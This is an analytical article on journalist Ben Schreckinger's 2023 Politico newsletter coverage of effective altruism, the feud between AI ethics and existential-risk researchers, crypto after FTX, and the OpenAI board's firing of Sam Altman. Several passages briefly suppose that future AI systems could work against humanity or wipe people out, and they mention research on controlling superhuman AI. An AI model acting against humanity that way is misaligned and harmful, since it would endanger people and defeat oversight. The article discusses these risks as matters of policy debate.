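# Ben Schreckinger's Politico reporting on AI safety, effective altruism and accelerationism

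## From campaign reporting to the politics of crypto and AI

Ben Schreckinger is an American journalist and national political correspondent at Politico, a Washington news organisation that covers politics and policy. In 2023 he wrote issues of Digital Future Daily, Politico's newsletter on how new technology changes the economy and political power. Three concern the groups competing over AI policy. *Inside the AI culture war* (May) is about a quarrel between two groups of AI researchers. *Washington watches as West Coast nerds fight for future of AI* (November) came after the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. For *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (December), he interviewed a Politico colleague, Brendan Bordelon, about the money behind that policy.

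Schreckinger started in political reporting and came to AI by way of crypto. He studied classics at Brown University, edited the student newspaper there and graduated in 2012. His first full-time job was at Politico. In a 2019 interview with PBS Frontline, Susan Glasser, Politico's editor in 2015, recalled sending "perhaps our youngest political reporter, also one of our most talented" to Trump Tower to cover Donald Trump's campaign launch. The job presumably went to someone so junior because few people then expected Trump to win.

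The assignment lasted through the primaries, and the campaign came to dislike his coverage. In March 2016 Trump's staff gave Schreckinger credentials for a victory event and then refused to let him in, according to CNN's *Trump campaign blocks Politico reporter from victory rally* (2016). In June he entered a rally in San Jose on a general admission ticket, and a campaign staffer and a security guard removed him after the staffer saw him typing on a laptop outside the press pen. Washingtonian's *Politico Editor Says Trump's Attempts to Bar Its Reporter "Will Not Work"* (2016) reports that the campaign was by then denying him credentials and that he had co-written a critical story about its manager, Corey Lewandowski.

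He also worked as a staff writer at Politico Magazine and as Washington correspondent for GQ, according to his publisher, Hachette Book Group. His 2021 book *The Bidens* covers the family's fifty-year rise to power. While reporting on the family, he corroborated some emails from a laptop linked to Joe Biden's son Hunter, though Politico cautioned that someone might have mixed fake material in with the genuine files. *New York Times* columnist Bret Stephens called the book "scrupulously reported". A spokesman for Biden's campaign had called one of Schreckinger's earlier articles, on a property deal by one of Biden's brothers, "an absolute joke". Schreckinger wrote about money, family ties and access well before he wrote about AI.

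### Digital Future Daily

The newsletter began in the spring of 2022. Sudeep Reddy, then Politico's global managing editor, wrote in a staff memo that Steve Heuser, the editor of Politico Magazine, had been its architect "this spring". The memo appears in Talking Biz News' *Politico names Heuser its global tech editor*. The year is inferred from *Politico global tech editor Heuser among the departures*, in which Roush (2026) dates Heuser's appointment as global tech editor to 2022. Heuser left Politico in a restructuring in March 2026.

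Reddy wanted the newsletter to widen Politico's coverage of "power and emerging industries", and each issue opened with a motto about how technology was "upending the global economy and its power structures". Its natural readers were people who make policy or try to influence it, as its advertising suggests. The wireless industry's trade association sponsored the May 2023 issue and used its ad to urge Congress to release more radio spectrum.

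Schreckinger was one of several writers. In January 2023 the staff list included Schreckinger, Derek Robertson, Heuser and Benton Ives. Mohar Chatterjee had joined by May. By November, Nate Robson and Daniella Cheslow had also joined, and Ives was no longer listed. According to his conference biography, SXSW's *Derek Robertson*, Robertson covered the overlap of new technology, politics and Silicon Valley culture. Schreckinger's byline is on issues from at least 30 January to 18 December 2023.

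An issue usually opened with a long piece by the reporter named at the top, followed by short items, often by someone else. In the December issue, much of the main piece is Bordelon's answers to Schreckinger's questions, and the short items are by Robertson and another colleague, Matt Berg. An opinion or figure attributed to "Schreckinger's newsletter" may therefore come from someone other than Schreckinger.

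### The three ideas in dispute

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. Its members have given money to fight global poverty and improve the lives of farmed animals, and some practise "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Part of the movement prioritises risks from advanced AI. Many in that part are longtermists, who hold that the effect of present actions on the far future matters a great deal morally because so many people may live then.

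An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might pose one. In the newsletter, the term nearly always refers to AI. Schreckinger explained it in May as the more distant risk that future AI systems could start working against humanity in ways people cannot stop. Researchers who prioritize the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions about jobs or prison sentences, object to the attention this risk gets.

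Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its followers want companies to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. When Schreckinger introduced them in November, he quoted one of their manifestos: "the force of technocapitalistic progress is inevitable". In his December conversation with Schreckinger, Bordelon said they agree with effective altruists that AI will transform the world, but "they just feel like it's going to be good".

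### Crypto after the collapse of FTX

Few of Schreckinger's newsletter issues on crypto are easy to find now. The fullest is *2023's crypto characters to watch* (January 2023), available as a blog copy of the email. He wrote it less than three months after FTX, the crypto exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried had founded, filed for bankruptcy protection on 11 November 2022 and Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive (Roberts, 2022). By the end of January Bankman-Fried was under indictment, and Schreckinger asked who would replace him as the face of crypto.

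He thought the obvious candidates were in trouble. Changpeng Zhao, founder of the rival exchange Binance, had helped bring Bankman-Fried down and gained from it, but reportedly faced possible criminal charges. Brian Armstrong's exchange, Coinbase, was laying off a fifth of its staff. Caitlin Long was an ally of the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, but the Federal Reserve had just refused an account to the bank Long founded, Custodia. A customer was suing Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss because their lending firm, Gemini, had halted withdrawals.

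Schreckinger suggested watching theorists instead. He reasoned that an industry in crisis might have to rethink its basic designs, which would suit "people who like to spend their time at drawing boards". He picked out Adam Back, a British cryptographer who had invented a precursor to Bitcoin and corresponded with Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor; Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum network, who had kept to writing papers while entrepreneurs built financial businesses on his system; and Silvio Micali, founder of the Algorand network. In the 1980s Micali had helped to invent zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Developers were now building these proofs into new blockchains, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run.

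The piece ends with a comparison to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who moved from theory to building the first computers. Schreckinger immediately qualified the comparison, writing that crypto had not proved itself nearly as significant as computing. A line at the foot of the issue discloses that he "is an investor in cryptocurrency". The three AI issues have no such disclosure. Nothing in the article looks like promotion, and most of its business news is bad, but his investment is relevant when weighing the hopeful ending.

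The article's forecast about Washington did not hold up well. In the December 2023 issue, Robertson cited a report by their colleague Jasper Goodman that a group of pro-crypto super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums) had collected $78 million for the 2024 election. The backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Coinbase and the Winklevoss twins. Two of the businesses that Schreckinger had described as hurt in January were therefore paying for crypto's return to politics by the end of the year. The donations don't bear on his other suggestion, that theorists would decide the technology's direction. He treated the politics and the technology as one question, but they may well have different answers.

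Schreckinger went to Miami in April 2023 for another of his crypto issues. Robertson recommended it in the May issue to readers curious about how the city's mayor, Francis Suarez, had "pivoted to broaden his political and tech policy profile" during crypto's slump. That description reveals little of what Schreckinger argued, but other coverage from that spring fits it. Suarez had been the first American politician to take his official salary in crypto. On 21 April, according to The Block's *Did America's crypto mayor just float the idea of running for President?* (2023), he discussed AI on a conference stage with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive. Suarez drew lessons for crypto from the "AI winter", when interest in AI and funding for it dried up, and hinted at higher office. In May Robertson relayed a Politico Playbook report that Kellyanne Conway, a former adviser to Trump,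 was promoting Suarez for vice president. In June Suarez filed to run for the Republican presidential nomination (Gomez Licon, 2023, *Crypto-friendly Miami Mayor Francis Suarez enters GOP presidential race*).

The November 2023 issue also has a crypto item, on Javier Milei's victory in Argentina's presidential election. It grouped Milei with Nayib Bukele of El Salvador as tech-minded right-wing populists, and noted that Milei had praised bitcoin as a return of money to the private sector but had announced no concrete plan for it. The item is unsigned, but Schreckinger may have written it, since his is the only name at the top of the issue.

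### Bankman-Fried and the movement he joined

Bankman-Fried belongs to both of Schreckinger's subjects, since he was the best-known advocate of crypto in Washington and among the best-known donors to effective altruism. The EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, has a biographical page on him titled *Sam Bankman-Fried*. This insiders' account is slightly careless, putting the bankruptcy on 2 November 2022 and the arrest in the same month, when he was arrested on 12 December. But it is frank about how closely the movement embraced him.

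According to that page, Bankman-Fried's parents were Stanford law professors and consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. He and his brother became "take-no-prisoners utilitarians". In his third year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he heard a talk on the ethics of career choice by William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of effective altruism's founders. Bankman-Fried had been thinking of working for an animal welfare group, but decided he could do more good in finance because his donations would let such a group hire many people instead of one. He joined the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his salary. He founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX two years later.

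Bankman-Fried's giving grew with his fortune, which peaked at an estimated $26.5 billion. In 2020 he donated $5.2 million to a committee supporting Joe Biden. In February 2022 FTX's foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away $100 million that year. He also courted Congress, and nearly 200 elected officials took his campaign contributions before the collapse, according to *The Sam Bankman-Fried trial could have been much worse for Washington, D.C.* (Roberts, 2023). Then it emerged that Alameda held much of its wealth in a token that FTX itself had issued, and that FTX had less than $1 billion in liquid assets against $9 billion in liabilities. The Future Fund shut down. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all counts in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

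Sam Bankman-Fried was the only name many people in Washington could connect with effective altruism, and Schreckinger used it to explain the movement in passing. In May 2023 he called it "the utilitarian movement sponsored by Sam Bankman-Fried". This is the weakest of his three descriptions. Bankman-Fried did fund effective altruism on a large scale in 2022, but the money had stopped six months before Schreckinger wrote, and the movement predated his funding, having recruited him when he was a student. It also had another rich patron throughout, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He and Cari Tuna had started Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving and a main funder of AI safety work.

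"Utilitarian" is partly right. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bankman-Fried held this view, and it has strongly influenced effective altruism. But MacAskill defines the movement as a project of working out how to do the most good with the resources one has, which a person can take up without believing that good results justify any means. According to the EA Forum page, some members feared after the collapse that Bankman-Fried's utilitarianism, or his habit of betting on expected value, had encouraged his conduct.

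By 20 November, less than three weeks after the verdict, Schreckinger was writing of "a worldview made infamous by Sam Bankman-Fried". This is fair as a description of effective altruism's reputation, which the movement's leaders helped damage. 80,000 Hours, its careers organisation, had presented him as a model of earning to give. Many early employees had left Alameda over his "risk management and business ethics", but the wider community did not distance itself from him. MacAskill and others disavowed him only after FTX collapsed.

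In December Schreckinger left Bankman-Fried out and called effective altruism "a prominent ideology in Silicon Valley circles" that puts great weight on the existential risks of AI. This description better fits the end of 2023, when Moskovitz was the donor who mattered in AI policy, but it makes the movement sound more Californian and more focused on AI than it was. MacAskill taught at Oxford, which Schreckinger himself had named in May, along with Berkeley, as a centre of AI research. Even Bankman-Fried, whose name had been shorthand for the movement, gave mainly to animal causes in his years at Jane Street, and later to work on global poverty, climate change and pandemics as well as AI safety.

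## May 2023: the quarrel between two groups of AI researchers

*Inside the AI culture war* came out on Monday 15 May 2023, the day before Congress began two days of hearings on AI. Altman testified on the first day, and Robertson (2023) covered that hearing later in the week in *The one big problem Washington faces on AI*. Schreckinger wrote about the experts whom Congress might ask for advice. He reported that the people who had thought most about AI's risks had divided into feuding camps and were attacking each other on Twitter and in the press.

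In Schreckinger's account, researchers focused on AI's present harms think those focused on existential risk are old, white and out of touch, and worry about science fiction while unfair prison sentences and biased screening of job applications hurt people now. Researchers worried about existential risk reply that the present-harms camp puts a fairly narrow set of issues ahead of humanity's survival. Schreckinger paraphrased both complaints and attributed neither to a specific person. He also called the present-harms camp younger and more diverse, but gave no figures. The description of the existential-risk camp as old is odd, because a few paragraphs later he wrote that its members often room with and date each other in college towns.

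Schreckinger thought that both sides had "very persuasive points" and that the feud was "sabotaging an effective AI response". He reasoned that leaders won't know what to do if they don't know what to worry about. His first claim is fair, but the second needs an example, such as a bill that failed because experts disagreed, and the issue doesn't include one. A government can also act on more than one risk at a time. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 and since revoked, dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests.

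Present-harms researchers make the more specific charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI does today. Jecker (2024) argued this in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined each premise of the argument and found it largely unsupported. They point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They allow for some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party.

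### The case for reconciliation

Much of the issue is devoted to a third group, who had argued for years that the two camps had more in common than either would admit. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made the case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Baum, 2016). In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.

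In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) calls the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and asks where each gets its views. Many futurists are longtermists, a position Baum derives from the principle that all lives count equally, including future ones. On this view, a technology that might end or transform civilisation matters more than almost anything else, even if the chance is small. Baum notes the irony that the same principle underlies opposition to racial bias. Presentists distrust speculation and prefer to work on existing systems.

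Baum's presentists are a much broader group than Schreckinger's social justice camp. They include most AI researchers, some of whom regard AI's effects on society as somebody else's job. Baum therefore wants to distinguish instead between people who pursue AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. This would make allies of someone who studies biased sentencing and someone who fears extinction.

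He also explains how work on present-day AI could help later. If computer scientists come to see bias or the safety of self-driving cars as part of their job, the habit may last until advanced AI arrives, and some may also start to think about future generations. Lawyers and officials who regulate today's systems learn how the technology works. Some technical problems, such as preventing unintended harm, arise in both weak and powerful systems.

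This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Baum's evidence that norms last is mostly an analogy with norms against slavery, racism and sexism, and he concedes that some technical research is useful only for particular applications. A method for correcting bias in a hiring program may not help anyone control a machine smarter than people.

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made a more concrete argument on the EA Forum in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*. He expected work on bias to have legal benefits as much as technical ones. Dealing with discriminatory AI, he expected, would require laws that define harm and let people seek redress, and those laws and the bureaucracy that comes with them could later hinder dangerous systems.

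Schreckinger introduced Carina Prunkl, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, as the author of a 2020 paper on the divide, *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, which she wrote with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge. Prunkl told him "There's a lot of common ground", but in the paper she and Whittlestone mainly argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" hide what people disagree about. The labels combine four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree, and a case can rank high on one and low on another. For example, an algorithm already in use might entrench inequality so deeply that nobody can undo it. Researchers who think in two camps may overlook this long-term effect of present-day AI.

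The labels also lead people to argue past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone's example is the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on when they would arrive. The two men's actual disagreement was over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. Prunkl and Whittlestone think other disagreements are just as real, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than future people, or whether the worst off should come first. They ask researchers to state such assumptions openly, though many disagreements would remain even if everyone did.

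Schreckinger presented these three as standing between the camps, but all of them had ties to the existential-risk side. Baum's institute studies global catastrophes. Casper uses "we" for the AI safety community in the post. Prunkl wrote her paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the paper describes as typically thought to focus on the long term. Nobody who works mainly on bias argues for reconciliation in the issue or is even quoted by name. Their absence matters because the argument about useful lessons gives people who fear extinction a reason to value work on bias, but gives bias researchers little reason to value work on extinction.

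Even some readers on the existential-risk side resisted the argument. One commenter on Casper's post referred to "intellectually weak concerns about 'AI bias'" and suggested that safety researchers should put less effort into good relations with the other camp. Another, a deep learning researcher, agreed with Casper and found the safety community "cliquey and dismissive". A third thought his points were broadly true but argued that some problems, such as detecting deception by an AI system, need a field of their own.

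### What the anonymous researchers said

Schreckinger relied on researchers he granted anonymity for the personal side of the feud. They described a close-knit world, clustered around a few college towns, whose members often blur work and private life. They said this was especially true of existential-risk circles, which include many effective altruists, and that people in such a world find it hard to see beyond factional disputes.

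One woman told Schreckinger that present-harms researchers often envy the other camp's lavish funding and media coverage. She also found many existential-risk researchers hard to work with because they took utilitarian thinking so literally. She once asked one of them to turn off a light, and they had a long fight over the costs and benefits of turning lights off at night. A man said his mental health had improved after he muted the loudest voices on both sides on Twitter, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on existential risk, and Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who works on bias.

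Anonymity makes sense, since people in a small field may depend on each other for jobs and grants. The testimony is good evidence that some insiders found the dispute personal and exhausting, and the comments under Casper's post are openly hostile in a similar way. But we can't tell from it how common this was, since Schreckinger did not say how many people he spoke to or which camp they belonged to. The remark about envy is one person's guess at other people's motives, and even if she was right, envious people can have a good argument. The light switch story may well be true, but it is one party's account of one conversation and has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

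### The pause letter and Hinton's reply to Gebru

The two flashpoints Schreckinger cited are easier to check, at least in part. In March 2023 Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Schreckinger described its demand too broadly, as a six-month pause on "AI research". Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the letter asked laboratories to stop only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.

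The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Reuters also noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Mitchell and her co-authors Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major then issued a joint statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

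The two sides fell out despite their common ground, apparently partly because they disagreed about whom to blame for AI's harms, which is harder to settle than a difference over timing. In its *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, wrote that these harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that regulators should work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

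The other dispute was over Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who had just left Google to warn about the technology. Critics complained that he had not backed female colleagues, including Gebru, when they raised concerns about bias inside the company years earlier. Gebru had left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. She says Google fired her, while the company says she resigned. Schreckinger quoted Hinton as responding that Gebru's concerns "weren't as existentially serious". This doesn't answer the complaint, because someone could agree that her concerns were less serious and still think he should have spoken up.

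Baum advised the two camps to scrutinise each other less and companies such as Microsoft and Google more. "Trying to unite people around a common enemy," he told Schreckinger. "That works sometimes." Two weeks later the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined Hinton in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi reported. To researchers concerned with present harms, the common enemy Baum had proposed must have seemed to be joining the other camp. In June, according to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru called the extinction narrative a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

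That month, Meyer (2023) counted at least three extreme positions in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*. Schreckinger's issue did not cover the one held by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who dismissed both sets of fears and wanted everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

### Whether the camps have come together since

Two studies of published research now allow a rough answer. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety and ethics by their vocabulary, then examined who had written with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one group. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connects 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with the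 21.5% they would expect if the labels were random.

The separation is real, but some of the figures are less dramatic than they look. Roytburg and Miller stress how few people connect the camps, with the best-connected 5% of authors lying on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so this concentration mostly reflects how academic co-authorship works. About half of the researchers with two or more papers had also used the vocabulary of both camps. Researchers can also read and use each other's work without writing papers together.

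The topics that the two fields study may be converging. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. Ethics papers still concentrate on discrimination and fairness, and safety papers on technical matters such as robustness and attacks on models. But the two sets have grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may account for some of the recent convergence by making everyone's prose similar.

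The two fields also sometimes work on different problems within the same topic. Both want to explain what AI systems do, but ethics researchers often ask whether a person can understand a decision and act on it, while safety researchers study a model's internal workings to monitor and control it. This looks most like what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share venues but talk past each other.

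Some members of the two groups have worked together directly. Hinton and Casper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, as did Deborah Raji, known for auditing biased systems, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of predictions of extinction. Roytburg and Miller criticise the report for largely neglecting bias and fairness, but this is too harsh, since the report has a section on bias. They are more hopeful about the new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, though they note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

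## November 2023: the OpenAI board crisis as a clash of ideologies

On Friday 17 November 2023, six months after Schreckinger wrote about the quarrel among researchers, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The board's stated reason, published in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as its chairman, and he quit the same day.

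The directors could do this because of OpenAI's unusual structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control. By November 2023, three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI, and the other three were independent and held no equity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat.

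Four of the six directors removed the other two, Altman and Brockman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Murati soon tried to bring Altman back, and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

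On Monday Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, signed the employees' letter. Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. The new board soon promised a review of the events and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer.

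*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) uses the episode to illustrate both the promise and the limits of OpenAI's governance structure. The board could fire a celebrated chief executive without asking investors, but it couldn't make the staff or Microsoft accept the decision.

### Schreckinger's reading

*Washington watches as West Coast nerds fight for future of AI* appeared on Monday 20 November, while Altman was still out as CEO. Schreckinger argued that the apparent business dispute was really an ideological schism between a board mostly sympathetic to effective altruism and Altman, who was more optimistic about AI and had become a hero to accelerationists.

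Other journalists gave the same explanation. That morning Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, likened the crisis to the collapse of Bankman-Fried's business a year earlier. The Columbia Journalism Review later reviewed the press's theories. One was that a research breakthrough had alarmed the board, though several sources doubted this. Another was infighting among directors, with Toner at the centre.

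Schreckinger compared the two sides to the Mensheviks and Bolsheviks, the factions into which Russia's Marxist party split in 1903. Both expected a revolution, but they disagreed about who could join the party and how to bring the revolution about. Few outsiders cared until the Bolsheviks took power in 1917. The comparison suits effective altruists and accelerationists because both expect AI to transform the world, and because their obscure quarrel might matter to everyone else. It fits the people in OpenAI's boardroom less well, since the Bolsheviks had a programme and a membership, whereas Altman belonged to no accelerationist organisation and the four directors had no agreed plan for AI.

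Schreckinger also complained that Washington was a bystander in the November crisis, which he contrasted with Altman's testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. Altman told senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed outside audits and a new agency that would license the most capable models and withdraw the licence of any company that broke safety standards. Senators from both parties received him warmly, and the Republican John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself.

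This is a fair description of that week. But governments rarely have a say in who runs a private company, and the agency Altman proposed would not have had a say either. The more serious gap was that Congress had passed no law on what OpenAI could build, whoever was in charge.

The next day in Digital Future Daily, Robertson (2023), in *Altman, Musk, and concentrated power in tech*, focused less on what the two sides believed than on how few people were involved. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI and was now tweeting at Sutskever about the firing. Brockman had been the first chief technology officer of Stripe, a payments company that raised early money from Musk and Peter Thiel, another OpenAI co-founder. Even Shear, who was supposed to bring change, was a visiting partner at Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran.

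Robertson argued that the beliefs of individual founders shape technology companies far more than they shape older corporations. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told him that Altman had changed OpenAI's core values so that anything that didn't advance AGI was "out of scope". Hammond also described a "cultish and borderline messianic employee culture". Robertson concluded that a very small group had "total, personalized control" over systems that shape society. "Total" overstates Altman's control, since his board had just fired him and he needed his employees and Microsoft to get his job back. But Robertson's account explains the outcome better than Schreckinger's does. Altman won because people the company depended on were loyal to him or had money at stake, and most of them could sign a letter supporting him without having a view on effective altruism.

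### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism developed on Twitter and in online newsletters, mostly through pseudonymous writers. Its best-known advocate, "Based Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded the AI hardware start-up Extropic. Forbes identified him on 1 December 2023, eleven days after Schreckinger's issue. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism and also recalls the accelerationism of the British philosopher Nick Land, who described capitalism and technology as a single process that drives itself and that people cannot control.

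Verdon and a pseudonymous co-author, "bayeslord", set out the argument in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It starts from the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with an outside source of energy will, under some conditions, tend to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. England thought this might help explain how life began. Verdon and his co-author took the idea much further, arguing that living things capture energy to grow and reproduce, that intelligent ones are better at finding it, and that markets coordinate the efforts of many intelligent beings. They inferred that physics favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations that use more energy, and that people should therefore follow the "will of the universe" by developing AI quickly and resisting attempts to control it centrally.

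The inference is weak. England's hypothesis is about physical systems such as collections of molecules, and it doesn't imply that civilisations will keep growing. A dead planet is also consistent with the laws of thermodynamics. Even if growth were likely, it wouldn't follow that growth is good or that anyone ought to help it along, since epidemics also spread in accordance with physics. And if technological progress is inevitable, as the manifesto Schreckinger quoted claims, it's unclear why it needs a movement.

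Accelerationists have better arguments that don't depend on thermodynamics. New technology has made people richer and longer-lived, many independent experimenters may find mistakes faster than one regulator, and strict safety rules could leave a few companies or a government in control of AI. Someone could accept all this about most technologies and still make an exception for one that might kill everybody. Verdon and his co-author are unlikely to reassure that person, because they disclaim any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. By that standard, machines replacing humans could count as a success.

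The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, a month before Altman's firing. He argued mainly from economics, claiming that technology is the main source of lasting growth and that free markets are the best way to spread its benefits. He listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the ideas of a campaign against progress, and named Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the patron saints of techno-optimism. He also wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". Delay may cause deaths if AI leads to new medicines, but by the same reasoning he should also have counted the people a badly built system might kill, and he assumed that number was negligible.

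Altman did not share that assumption, at least in public. He had written on his blog in 2015 that a superhuman machine might wipe people out in pursuit of some other goal. In 2023 he asked the Senate for licences and signed the statement on extinction. Pluralistic, the writer Cory Doctorow's blog, noted that Altman was "said to be an accelerationist", and there was little evidence beyond that. Schreckinger claimed only that accelerationists had made Altman a hero. They could cheer for him because he was releasing products quickly and had fallen out with people they disliked, but their support is little evidence of why the board fired him.

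### The directors' ties to effective altruism

Two of the four directors, Toner and McCauley, had clear ties to the movement. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that they had worked in it. Toner had been at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. D'Angelo had no comparable role. His nearest connection was a seat on the board of Asana, the software company Moskovitz then ran. Sutskever worried a great deal about AI safety and co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, but he was not part of the movement.

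"Mostly sympathetic" therefore overstates the case, unless anyone who takes extinction seriously counts as a sympathiser. On that definition Altman would have qualified too.

The two directors without such ties, Sutskever and D'Angelo, also did much of the work of removing Altman. In October 2025 Sutskever testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI over the company's shift from nonprofit to business. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and sent the independent directors a 52-page memo arguing for it. He thought the person who asked him to prepare it was most likely D'Angelo.

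The four directors also did not behave like a settled faction. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that, as Sutskever recalled, praised the rival AI company Anthropic. He considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, discussed it with Altman, and at one point supported removing her from the board. A few weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman.

Sutskever's explanation of the timing is not ideological either. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and several directors had left in quick succession. One was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who left in March 2023, according to Platformer.

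### Candour or safety?

Before Schreckinger's issue went out, there was already some public evidence that the board had not fired Altman over a dispute about safety. On 18 November Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the firing resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, and had nothing to do with safety practices. Early on 20 November, Shear wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Neither man had taken part in the decision, but both had asked the board about it.

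The review that the new board promised reached the same conclusion. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances, and its public statement had described its reasons accurately. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted hastily and given Altman no chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that there had been "a significant breakdown in trust" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

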